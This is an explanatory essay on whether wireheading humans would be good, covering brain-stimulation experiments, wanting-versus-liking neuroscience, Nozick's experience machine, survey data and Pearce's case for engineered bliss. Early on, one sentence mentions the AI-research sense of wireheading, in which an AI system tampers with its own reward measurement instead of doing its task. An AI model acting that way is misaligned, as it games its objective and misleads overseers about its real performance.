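# Would Wireheading Humans Be Good? Pleasure, Value and the Happiness-Maximizing AI

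## What wireheading is and what electrodes in the brain do

Wireheading a person means producing pleasure or reward by acting directly on the brain, so that the pleasure no longer depends on what the person does or what happens in the world. People usually picture a wire and a button, but a drug or a genetic change with the same effect would also count. The ethical question is whether this would be good, for one person or for humanity as a whole. It is hardest for hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself, because they seem committed to welcoming something that most people say they would refuse.

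The word goes back to the American science-fiction writer Larry Niven. In one of his detective stories, the investigator Gil Hamilton finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning. The friend starved while a current ran into the pleasure centre of his brain. According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), the story first ran in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction* as "The Organleggers" and later became "Death by Ecstasy". In the Nautilus interview *Our Messy Cyborg Past and Future* (2026), Mike Jay, a cultural historian and the author of *Wireheads* (2026), says the term came into use in the 1970s and grew into a name for the ultimate addiction to technology. AI researchers have since borrowed it for a different problem, in which an AI system tampers with the measurement of its own reward instead of doing its task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language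 Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) uses the term in this sense.

Even when applied to humans, "wireheading" can mean three quite different things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

- **A crude electrode.** A wire runs into some reward-related part of the brain, and someone presses a button. This has happened.
- **Constant maximal pleasure.** This is hypothetical. Luke Muehlhauser, in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, imagines a machine that gives its user more-than-orgasmic pleasure for an abnormally long life, aboard a craft fired into deep space so that nobody can ever interfere. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, the better-known thought experiment, supplies a whole life of convincing experiences and not just the pleasure.)
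- **A raised but varying mood.** People tend to drift back to a characteristic level of mood after good and bad events, their hedonic set-point. Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, a student essay, treats wireheading as lifting that level. Someone with a high set-point still enjoys a good meal and still feels worse after stubbing a toe. David Pearce's "gradients of bliss", moods that vary within a wholly pleasant range, are a more ambitious relative.

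An objection to one of these may not apply to the others. For example, starving while pressing the button is a serious problem with the crude electrode but not with a raised set-point. The Dalai Lama, whom Taylor quotes, told a neuroscience congress in 2005 that if a riskless electrode could remove negative emotions and leave the critical mind intact, "I would be the first patient."

### Rats and patients

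James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, published the founding experiment in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains, several of them in the septal area, a region near the midline, and put each rat in a box with a lever that sent current through the electrode when pressed. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in twelve hours and all but stopped when the experimenters cut the current. In their title, Olds and Milner called the effect "positive reinforcement", a term for anything that makes an animal repeat what it has just done, whatever the animal feels. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* (1956), which Olds wrote for general readers, described the effect as pleasure. In a later technical paper, *Self-stimulation of the brain* (1958), Olds traced the rewarding sites along a midline system running up from the midbrain through the hypothalamus, and found that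 the cells for punishment were separate.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began putting electrodes into people's brains in 1950, at Tulane University in New Orleans. According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000), roughly 100 patients received them over three decades, at first people with schizophrenia and later people with various other conditions. Heath let a few of them control the current themselves.

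One patient, a man with narcolepsy, had a small stimulator with a built-in counter for seventeen weeks. José Delgado, another pioneer of brain implants, recounts the case in *Physical Control of the Mind*. The man most often stimulated a point in the septal region. It made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. Pressing the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason to press it other than enjoyment. In the abstract of *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 paper on two patients, Heath concluded that people will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

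The most famous patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man with a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, drawing on Heath's 1972 account, reports that B-19 pressed a button to stimulate his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour period, about once every nine seconds. He pressed it 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested whenever Heath's team took the device away.

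Heath's aim was to make B-19 heterosexual. He showed him a pornographic film, then paid a prostitute $50 to have sex with him while the current ran, and called the result a success. B-19 had agreed to this while in police custody for possessing marijuana. proto.life's *The Shocking Thing About the Brain* (2018) reports that Heath also tested LSD and the drug bulbocapnine on African-American prisoners who did not know what they were taking, allegedly for the CIA, though Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reports finding no reliable reference for CIA funding. In another experiment, Heath's group gave a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures a lever and a button, and kept changing which electrode each one controlled. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, note that the published report never mentions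 his consent, and they use the case as their clear example of mind control.

These abuses damage Heath's evidence as well as his reputation. A man in custody is not a reliable source on his own pleasure when his doctor hopes for a particular answer. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein, quoted in Scientific American, accused Heath of working without controls and of reading what he wanted into the data.

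Other findings from the same region are also less spectacular than B-19's. According to the clinical case report *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, Heath described varying degrees of sexual arousal in 54 patients in 1964, but no orgasms from the current. Surgeons elsewhere tried septal stimulation for severe pain, and *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* collects their results. In a 1967 series, only one of six patients got satisfactory relief. In a group of nineteen, twelve got partial relief, and stronger current produced a feeling of well-being and relaxation. Another surgeon's patients reported flushing and nausea.

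The best-documented case of compulsion comes from outside Tulane. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, though never orgasm. The sensations were strongest when she ran the device continuously at 75% of maximum with short bursts at full power. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She continued despite heart rhythm disturbances and tampered with the device to increase its effect. At times she begged for someone to limit her access, then soon demanded the stimulator back. In the last two years of this she had frequent anxiety attacks and became almost completely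 inactive.

Popular retellings leave out most of this detail. In Taylor's essay, a depressed man presses 1,500 times an hour. That looks like B-19's count for a three-hour session misreported as an hourly rate, although Taylor took the figure from a popular book and may have another patient in mind. Taylor also infers from the Tulane work that people who are not depressed do not press compulsively, but Heath's subjects were patients, and the inference relies on a remark he made to journalists. For the common story of rats that press until they starve, Taylor cites a 1965 experiment on animals that were already short of food. Jay told Nautilus that the early finding of a "pleasure centre" spread through futurology, science fiction and film, and that two or three decades later scientists reported that the brain has no such single centre.

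### Wanting and liking

Many researchers have replaced the idea of a pleasure centre with a distinction between wanting and liking, which the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues at the University of Michigan have worked out since the late 1980s. Wanting is the motivation to get something, and liking is the pleasure of having it. They claim that partly separate brain systems produce the two, so either can change without the other.

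To test this they needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal works for a reward, since effort measures wanting. They counted facial reactions to taste. A sweet taste makes a rat lick its lips and stick out its tongue rhythmically, and a bitter one makes it gape. Human infants and other primates make many of the same movements. The count changes with the body's needs, as a measure of pleasure should. Hungry rats lick their lips more when they taste sugar than full rats do. Water saltier than the sea normally disgusts both rats and people, but when their bodies are short of salt, the rats lick their lips and the people report that it tastes good.

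Experiments using that measure change the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger once widely taken for the brain's pleasure signal. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* reviews the main results. Lowering dopamine does not reduce liking. Chocolate milk tastes as good as ever to people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, and volunteers on dopamine-blocking drugs still enjoy amphetamine or cocaine but want it less. Mice with high dopamine work harder for sweet food and resist distraction better, but they show no more pleasure when they get it, so raising dopamine increases wanting alone. Wanting can even arise without past pleasure. Rats that had never lacked salt showed the neural signs of wanting it the first time they encountered it while short of salt, though every earlier taste of strong salt had been unpleasant.

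Liking depends on a few small areas of the brain called "hedonic hotspots". Berridge and colleagues inject tiny amounts of opioid-like drugs into one spot of a rat's brain after another and watch how its face reacts to sugar. In the hotspots, the drug makes sugar more pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes one hotspot of about 0.8 cubic millimetres at the back of the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Injecting the same drug into the front half of that structure reduces liking. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge calls the liking circuit small and fragile compared with the large and robust dopamine system for wanting, and suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

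The theory has so far been used mainly to explain addiction. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that drugs make the dopamine system lastingly oversensitive in vulnerable people, so that wanting grows while liking stays the same. Their newest review, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), extends this to opioids, though they concede that this extension is controversial. A review from July 2026, *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, applies the same distinction between wanting and liking to overeating.

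The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls disputes this theory. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that the brain's specification of a reward as a goal explains both an animal's effort to reach the goal and its emotion on reaching it. Human evidence on opioids is also mixed. In *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses* (2025), the opioid fentanyl changed neither wanting nor liking responses in the brains of people playing for money, perhaps because money is the wrong sort of reward to test. An earlier experiment that also used erotic pictures, *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, did find that opioids play a role in pleasure. In humans, the evidence is stronger for the dopamine half of the theory than for the opioid half.

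Muehlhauser concludes from these experiments that people do not act for the sake of pleasure alone. That counts against psychological hedonism, the claim that people only ever desire pleasure, but not against hedonism as a view about what is good. Someone can accept that people want money, salt and a trip to Costa Rica for their own sakes and still hold that only the pleasure in their lives makes those lives go well.

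### Could an electrode give craving without pleasure?

In the essay "Are wireheads happy?", the psychiatrist Scott Alexander combined the two bodies of evidence to argue that wireheads may not be happy, even though they look it. Rats and patients get upset when someone removes the current, and they will do almost anything to get it back, but the wanting system produces this behaviour and can run without liking. So a person might go to great trouble to have the electrode put in and end up with no happiness, only an overwhelming urge to keep the current on.

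This seems right as a warning about evidence. Press counts measure wanting, so the 7,500 presses of Olds and Milner's rat are not direct evidence of how the rat felt. The woman who begged others to take the stimulator from her, and then demanded it back, closely fits Alexander's description. But the records don't support extending the claim to every electrode. B-19 and the man with narcolepsy both said the current felt good, and the woman with the thalamic electrode had real erotic sensations before her life fell apart. They probably felt some pleasure, mixed with frustration and much weaker than the pressing suggests. If Rolls is right that wanting and liking come from one source, the gap between them, which Alexander's argument depends on, is also narrower than Berridge's work implies.

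A simpler reply is to build a better device. If liking has its own sites in the brain, an engineer could target them, and Alexander concedes that going all the way toward liking would differ from ordinary wireheading only in where the probe sits. In a recent animal study, Morales and Berridge (2026) stimulated two hotspots in the cortex using optogenetics, which switches on chosen neurons with light, and liking for sweetness increased. The same stimulation reduced liking in a strip of cortex between the hotspots. The sites that produced wanting were more widespread, and some of them lay inside that strip. A well-placed probe could therefore increase enjoyment itself, though a badly placed one could make an animal seek a reward more while enjoying it less.

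Nobody has shown that such a device could create pleasure from nothing. The hotspot experiments amplify the pleasure of sugar already on the tongue, an effect that the Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes as a "gloss" the brain paints onto a sensation. One set of sites also may not work for every kind of enjoyment. The philosophical paper *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* contrasts a "bolt-on" view, on which music, drink and sport all become pleasant through the same circuit, with a "dissimilarity" view, on which they do not. It judges that the research so far leans toward a shared circuit. A shared circuit would make a pleasure machine easier to design.

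These are engineering and surgical problems. Most people who reject wireheading would still reject it if a device did produce pleasure, so their objection can't be only that the electrode fails to do so.

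## The argument that pleasure is not the only good

The best-known case for refusing a working pleasure device is *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, a short 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and one of the founders of AI alignment research. He argues against the claim that every human value comes down to happiness, an idea he found in Sam Harris's book *The End of Faith*.

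1. The futurist Greg Stock told Yudkowsky that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing, because they would be more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them. So at least one person, fully expecting more pleasure, prefers less. Whether that preference is wise is a further question.
2. People usually enjoy getting what they pursue, but enjoyment need not be their only reason for pursuing it. Someone who takes ibuprofen while writing a blog post wants the pain to stop and may care more about the post. For all value to reduce to happiness, happiness must be the only consequence that counts, and being the most important one in every decision is not enough. The logic is sound, but it only tells hedonists how much they have to prove.
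3. Yudkowsky then concedes something. A screensaver making beautiful pictures in a closed room, where nobody ever sees them, has no value in his view, and he can't think of any lifeless object he would value as an end. Hedonists have always said that value requires experience, and they have a simple explanation for it.
4. The pill gives joy without a discovery, and the screensaver gives beauty without a viewer. Yudkowsky proposes that full value needs both parts, a real achievement and somebody's joy in it. Everything else in the essay depends on this claim, and he offers it as a report of his own moral intuition. It fits his examples, but he gives no independent argument for it.
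5. Perhaps he only dreads knowing that his life is fake. So he imagines a holodeck, the simulated environment from *Star Trek*, where people fall in love with "mindless wallpaper". He would not enter it even if a pill let him forget the truth afterwards. That shows he isn't merely avoiding future unhappiness. A hedonist can still think he is wrong about his own good.
6. He also values freedom. Two futures might feel identical to everyone in them, and he would rate them differently if a hidden puppet master had arranged one of them.
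7. He concludes that he has many terminal values, things he values for their own sake, such as art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship, and that none of them reduces to anything else. His examples don't take him that far. One extra good, perhaps contact with reality, would explain the pill and the holodeck, and a reader could accept both cases and believe in exactly two goods.

That last claim is now usually called the complexity of value. It is very plausible as a description of what people care about, but it needs more support as a claim about what is good, because Yudkowsky writes throughout about what he values. Someone who thinks that things are good simply because they are valued can infer the second claim from the first, but hedonists reject that view. Yudkowsky also objects that reducing everything to happiness makes it hard to explain how people care about others except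 for the warm glow. This is an objection to the view that people seek only their own pleasure, and it does not apply to utilitarian hedonists, who count everyone's pleasure equally.

### From what people want to what is good

Luke Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) tries to support the argument with science. He first asks people about his pleasure machine in deep space, and most refuse it. Since people can misjudge their own desires, he then backs up the refusal with the research on wanting and liking. He suggests that pleasure so easily looks like the only aim because single neurons in the ventral pallidum have been recorded carrying signals for wanting, liking and learning together.

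A reader's comment under the essay sets out the argument Muehlhauser is attacking: people ultimately desire only pleasure, we should maximize whatever people ultimately desire, and therefore we should maximize pleasure. The neuroscience is evidence against the first premise, psychological hedonism, but the commenter doubted that anyone serious argues this way. The philosopher Stephen Law, in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Experience Machine Beckons. How Should We Respond?* (2026), calls the premise implausible on ordinary grounds, such as people's reasons for giving to charity.

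To conclude from Muehlhauser's evidence that pleasure is not the only good, we need a further premise, roughly that getting what you want is good for you whether or not you enjoy it. Philosophers call this a desire theory of well-being. But the same neuroscience makes that premise harder to believe. Wanting and liking diverge most in addiction, where wanting is a terrible guide to what is good for you. The woman who turned up her thalamic stimulator all day wanted the current, but few people would say that having it was good for her. A desire theorist can reasonably reply that only desires that survive reflection count, but then the mice that worked harder for sugar are no longer evidence, since they weren't reflecting on their desires.

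Desire theories may not rule out artificial happiness. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions the usual assumption that they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that some people want to plug in and, on a desire theory, would be better off doing so.

### Nozick's machine is not a wire

Robert Nozick argued from desire to value in a different way. In the 1974 passage reprinted as *The Experience Machine*, "superduper neuropsychologists" float a customer in a tank with electrodes on the brain and supply experiences the customer has chosen from a large library, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years the customer comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. The experiences seem real to the customer in the tank. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others.

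Nozick expects people to refuse, and he suggests three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. The machine also confines us to a world that people made. He then imagines further machines to supply what is missing. One would turn you into whoever you want to be, and another would produce whatever results you would have produced in the world. He thinks we would still want to live our lives ourselves, which these machines don't let us do.

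In Nozick's 1989 version, the machine runs for life and erases the memory of entering it. He adds the case of a man who is proud of his art and his loving family and never learns that the critics are pretending, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would call that a wonderful life, however happy it feels. Nozick thinks connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. On this view, our refusal to enter the machine is evidence that connection to reality already has value. This avoids the trouble with desire theories, but only if nothing else explains the refusal better.

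He also has an argument that doesn't involve the machine. Given two lives with the same total happiness, most people prefer the one that gets better over time, and would give up some happiness to have it. If they are right, the total isn't all that matters. This counts against maximizing a sum of pleasure, but it doesn't show that anything besides happiness is good.

The tank and the wire are different cases, though people often treat them as the same. The tank supplies a rich and varied but false life, whereas the wire supplies only pleasure, so someone could sensibly accept the tank and refuse the wire. Nozick's complaint about living in a delusion mostly doesn't apply to wireheading, because a wirehead can know exactly where she is and what the current is doing. His complaint that the person in the tank does nothing and is nobody in particular applies more strongly, because the wirehead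 lacks even the illusion of writing a novel or making a friend. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, argues that the tank is a poor test of hedonism because it offers more than pleasure, possibly including chances to pursue truth or beauty.

### What people choose when researchers ask them

The argument from the experience machine works best as an inference to the best explanation. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) lay out its two main premises in *Freebie Problem*. The first is that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The second is that the best explanation for this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Surveys since 2010 have cast doubt on both premises.

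The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, reversed the question. He told undergraduates to imagine that their whole life had been a computer program and asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. His *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) reports newer online surveys of American adults. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes a 2018 study in which Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a machine with a pill. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland made life inside and outside the machine equally happy.

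| Survey | Offer | Respondents | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Weijers | Machine for a stranger who has already spent half his life in one | 77 students | 54.5% |
| Weijers | Permanent machine for yourself, with more pleasure and no illness | 140 US adults | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, after family and friends have entered machines of their own | 101 US adults | 68% |
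| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life unknown | 24 students | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life is in a maximum-security prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine; real life is as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of Nozick's machine | not given | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Experience pill | not given | 53% |
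| Rowland | Machine for a stranger, no happier than his real life | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Inglis | Constant heroin-like high for every sentient being | students at a Chinese university | 5.3% |

In Nozick's question, reality is also the life the respondent already has, so someone who simply dislikes change will refuse the machine and appear to value reality. Psychologists call an irrational preference for the way things are status quo bias. De Brigard's reversal separates this bias from a love of reality by making the machine the familiar option. If only reality mattered, nearly everyone should leave the machine, but only about half did. The Monaco result is the most striking, because half the students turned down a life that was both real and apparently more pleasant. But with 24 people in a group, the margin of error is around 20 points either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy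 says that only 13% chose reality once De Brigard reversed the question, but that figure is for the prison version alone.

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers called status quo bias the best explanation of the original refusal, but his later results suggest it plays a smaller role. Acceptance rose by about 40 points between Nozick's scenario and the one about a stranger who has already lived half in the machine. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger and only 12 to neutralizing the status quo. The evidence for those last 12 points is also weak. In a 2011 run, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for the half-and-half stranger and 45 of 93 for an ordinary one, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. In the 2012 survey, the difference seems to have been small enough to be chance.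 Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tentatively puts the whole effect at 25%. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still relies on the bias but now adds risk aversion.

Many refusals also had little to do with whether pleasure is the only good. Among the students who turned down Nozick's machine, 34% ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break. Another 9% found coming out every two years depressing. Philosophical training doesn't prevent such mistakes. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality made similar ones, compared with 39% of laypeople.

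Basil Smith (2011) had a better explanation for at least some of the resistance to change. Leaving any life, real or simulated, means losing particular people and places, and wanting to keep them is not irrational. Weijers's newer surveys fit this explanation. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68% when friends and family had gone into machines of their own, and he concludes that people matter more than reality. But it is unclear whether the respondents who changed their minds had hedonist reasons. The machine offered improved copies of the same people in both versions, so these respondents may have cared about the real ones, which is not a hedonist reason. Or they may have had the hedonist reason that life outside had become lonely and much less pleasant.

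Rowland has the best objection to reading any of this as support for hedonism. Someone can believe that reality is good in itself and still choose the machine because it offers so much more pleasure. When Rowland removed the extra pleasure, 73 of 81 people chose the real life for the stranger. Only one of the 73 wrote that they would have chosen "it makes no difference", which the survey didn't offer. But the result proves less than it seems to, because anyone with any doubt that pleasure is the only good should choose reality when both lives are equally pleasant. A figure of 90% is roughly what one would expect if few people were certain hedonists.

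The pill and the heroin-like high are the most relevant cases for wireheading, and people respond to them very differently. A small majority would take the pill, which changes how a person feels but not how they perceive the world, making it closer to a raised mood than to Nozick's tank. Inglis's machine would give everyone the heroin-like high, which is pure pleasure with no virtual world, and almost nobody agreed that this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve". That question is partly a moral one, and some respondents may have pictured boredom or squalor despite the description. Still, people who take the pill can go on with their lives, whereas the universal high would replace those lives, and this probably explains much of the difference in responses.

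### How hedonists explain the refusal

If the intuition against the machine is this sensitive to wording, a hedonist can try to explain it away. Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this relies on psychological hedonism, and that people who refuse the machine are counterexamples to it. Another version of the argument avoids this objection. Suppose people come to want reality for its own sake because, in ordinary life, pleasures based on false beliefs tend to end badly. Their desire then doesn't aim at pleasure, but it is no evidence either way about whether reality is good where illusions never end badly.

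The paradox of hedonism supports the same conclusion. People who aim only at pleasure tend to get less of it than people absorbed in science or friendship. A hedonist should therefore want people to care about discovery for its own sake, and should expect such people to recoil from Stock's pill. On this account, Yudkowsky would have had his intuition whether or not hedonism was true, so the intuition is weak evidence against it. But a hedonist who gives this explanation values absorption only as a means to pleasure, and a wire is a more direct means. Once the wire exists, the hedonist has to say that the recoil is a mistake and the pill is better.

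Ben Bramble tries to avoid that conclusion by denying that a hedonist must plug into the machine. He argues that the machine has to erase your memories to make its experiences convincing, so it might replace you with somebody else. He also argues that computers in the mid-2010s were too primitive to supply the pleasures of love and friendship. Both arguments contradict what Nozick stipulates in his thought experiment. But the second also applies to wireheading, which provides no company, if friendship gives a kind of pleasure that electric current alone can't produce.

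Roger Crisp, a prominent hedonist, gives his own view a harder test by comparing a life of writing a great novel, making discoveries and loving people with one that feels exactly the same but takes place inside a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the person living them, but most people feel that the first is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that the first life also does more for everyone else, so we may be mistaking its moral worth for a benefit to the person living it. Surveys show that people do confuse the two. Some respondents refused the machine because of their responsibilities to others, even after being told to set those aside. But the reply does not easily explain the case of Nozick's deceived artist, who seems unlucky for reasons unrelated to his contribution to the world.

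In 2011, a pseudonymous writer, muflax, bluntly challenged this argument in a LessWrong post titled "Why No Wireheading?" muflax had collected every argument against wireheading a search turned up and found most of them question-begging. The post asked what it means to "value" something apart from the reward it brings, and how anyone would know if they were wrong about it. To muflax, such talk sounded like people saying they sensed the Holy Ghost. If muflax wanted something, got it and felt no reward, the natural conclusion would be that muflax had wrongly predicted a reward, not that the thing was valuable in itself.

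That test is circular because only a feeling of reward counts as success. A parent who leaves money to a child will be dead when the money arrives and will feel nothing, but the parent's plan has not failed. The hedonist also needs an unproved premise, that pleasure is good, though almost everybody accepts it. The dispute is over whether pleasure is the only good.

The challenge is harder to answer when it concerns pain. An electrode that produced agony would be terrible for the person attached to it, even with no injury or false belief involved, and nobody would say the agony needed a real wound to be fully bad. Yudkowsky's rule that full value requires both a feeling and a fact has no obvious counterpart for pain, so it is fair to ask why pleasure should need the fact. His defenders might say that good and bad things don't have to mirror each other. Or they might say that pleasure from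 a wire has some value and joy in something real has more, which seems the better answer and fits his phrase "full value". But if bare pleasure has some value, a large enough amount of it might outweigh everything a wirehead gives up, and Rowland's pleasure-weighted non-hedonist would already make that trade.

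## The case for engineered happiness, from electrodes to permanent well-being

A wirehead gives up nearly everything else for pleasure. David Pearce, a British philosopher, thinks this sacrifice is unnecessary. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) proposes redesigning the nervous system so that no person or animal ever suffers again, while people go on working, loving and arguing in moods far better than any they know today. Pearce has defended the idea ever since on his website, HedWeb.

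### The duty to end suffering

Pearce makes the moral argument most clearly in a talk, HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007). He argues that someone who has just caught a hand in a door doesn't care about art or friendship until the pain stops, so stopping agony takes priority over other goods. No person or moment is special, so a stranger's agony deserves the same priority. Until recently nobody could do much about most suffering. He expects biotechnology to change that, and says people who could then prevent suffering and don't will share the blame for it. Pearce thinks someone who also values art, friendship and justice can accept this argument.

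The argument is weakest where it moves from urgency to importance. Agony also drives out concern for other people, but that doesn't show that they matter less. The argument still supports a strong duty to relieve intense suffering. It gives no reason to make contented people ecstatic, which Pearce agrees is much less urgent.

Pearce targets the hedonic set-point because he thinks better circumstances can't raise happiness for long, even for lottery winners and newlyweds. Twin studies suggest that people partly inherit their set-points. He concludes that even a perfect society would leave people about as happy as hunter-gatherers. This conclusion is too strong, since Pearce admits that it is hard to prove and also says that prolonged stress can lower the set-point. If so, reforms that remove the stress should help.

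In the essay *Wirehead Hedonism*, Pearce calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". He prefers genetic change, with parents choosing their children's set-points, first by screening embryos and later by editing genes. His models are "hyperthymic" people, a small minority who are nearly always very happy but whose moods still rise and fall. *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, discusses one of them, Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain or anxiety. Pearce wants researchers to study such people for hidden drawbacks. He also says that progress on designer babies stalled after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos, and he expects suffering to last for several more centuries.

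### Why the bliss should vary

Pearce has practical reasons for not proposing constant maximum pleasure for everyone. Wireheads don't want to raise children, so natural selection would work against them. Someone in uniform bliss would also learn nothing from their feelings, because nothing would feel better or worse than anything else. And if life elsewhere in the universe is suffering, only people who can still plan and build could rescue it.

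These reasons make gradients of bliss the prudent option for now, but none of them implies that uniform bliss would be bad for the person who has it. In 1995 Pearce called wireheading a legitimate choice by utilitarian standards. In the 2007 talk he says he may be dismissing it too quickly, since robots might one day do everything unpleasant or dull while people enjoy perfect bliss.

Suppose someone's moods run from −10 on the worst days to +10 on the best, and 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If an engineer added 80 to every value, the moods would run from +70 to +90.

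| Event | Mood now | Mood after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a close friend | −10 | +70 |
| Rejection for a job | −4 | +76 |
| Ordinary afternoon | 0 | +80 |
| Offer of the job | +6 | +86 |
| Best day of the year | +10 | +90 |

The job offer still feels 10 points better than the rejection, so it is still worth preparing for the interview. Choices under risk stay the same too. If applying brings an even chance of +6 or −4, its average is +1, which beats an ordinary afternoon at 0. After the change the average is +81, which still beats the afternoon's +80, because adding a constant never alters the order of the averages. Pearce argues more generally that an intelligent response to the world depends on sensitivity to differences, not on the absolute level. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven can keep that preference and enjoy both far more.

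But the absolute level does matter when a choice affects how long someone lives. Suppose a climber has 40 years left and an average mood of +2, and a climb would raise her mood by 5 points for a year but carries a 1% risk of death. The expected loss is 1% of 40 years at +2, or 0.8, which is less than the gain of 5, so if she simply adds up pleasure she should go. If the change raises her average mood to +82, the expected loss is 32.8 and she should stay at home. Happier people might therefore be much more careful with their lives. This fits Pearce's prediction that very happy people will have a fierce will to survive, but he also expects them to take on daunting challenges.

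The example also assumes that a gap of 10 points feels as large at +80 as it does at 0, which may not be true. A candle that is obvious in a dark room is hard to see at noon. If moods work the same way, engineers would have to widen the range as well as raise it. Evidence from hyperthymic people suggests that a modest rise leaves people responsive to events, but it doesn't show whether they would still respond if an ordinary afternoon felt eight times better than today's best day.

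Some people worry that +80 would soon feel ordinary without lows to compare it with. Pearce replies, as Katherine Power reports in *The End of Suffering* (2006), that some people are depressed all their lives without needing happy periods for contrast, so lifelong happiness should be possible too.

### Motivation, grief and judgment

Someone who touches a hot stove has to pull away at once, and a drop in well-being from +80 to +70 may not feel urgent enough when +70 is still wonderful. Pearce suggests connecting damage-sensing nerves to cells that produce slightly less pleasure than their neighbours, and he points out that robots can avoid damage without feeling anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Power that something other than pain could make the hand pull away, but that psychological pain is a much more complex problem. He advised waiting until people are wise enough to get it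 right. Pearce compares waiting with refusing early anaesthesia, which doctors adopted within a year of its first public demonstration in 1846, before they understood the risks. The comparison supports risky treatment for people in despair, but Pearce concedes that people who are fairly satisfied with life have strong grounds for caution.

On ambition, Pearce argues that happy people do more. Much of his evidence concerns dopamine, which makes animals explore more and find more things worth pursuing. But in Berridge's experiments, dopamine increased only wanting, not liking. The 1995 manifesto places the brain's pleasure centres in the dopamine system, and its argument that bliss never gets boring relies on rats that never tire of pressing a lever to stimulate their brains, which is also evidence of wanting. Pearce acknowledges the distinction in *Wirehead Hedonism*, but it leaves him with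 a design problem. Raising only dopamine might make people more driven without making them happier, while raising only opioid activity might leave them content to do nothing. Pearce needs both to rise together, and he admits that the present link between happiness and motivation may be an accident of evolution.

Grief raises a different problem. On the new scale, the day a close friend dies feels seven times as good as the best day of the year does now. Pearce replies that happiness needs no more justification than seeing red does, and that dwelling on past horrors for its own sake only adds to the misery. The mourner's mood would still fall as far as it does today, but she would feel no pain. Whether that is a loss depends on whether hurting is part of loving someone or just something bereavement happens to do to human brains. Many people would think that a man who felt wonderful at his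 friend's funeral hadn't taken in what had happened, however well he behaved. This seems the best objection to gradients of bliss. It is a reason to let people sometimes fall below the new minimum, but it doesn't justify most of the suffering they now go through.

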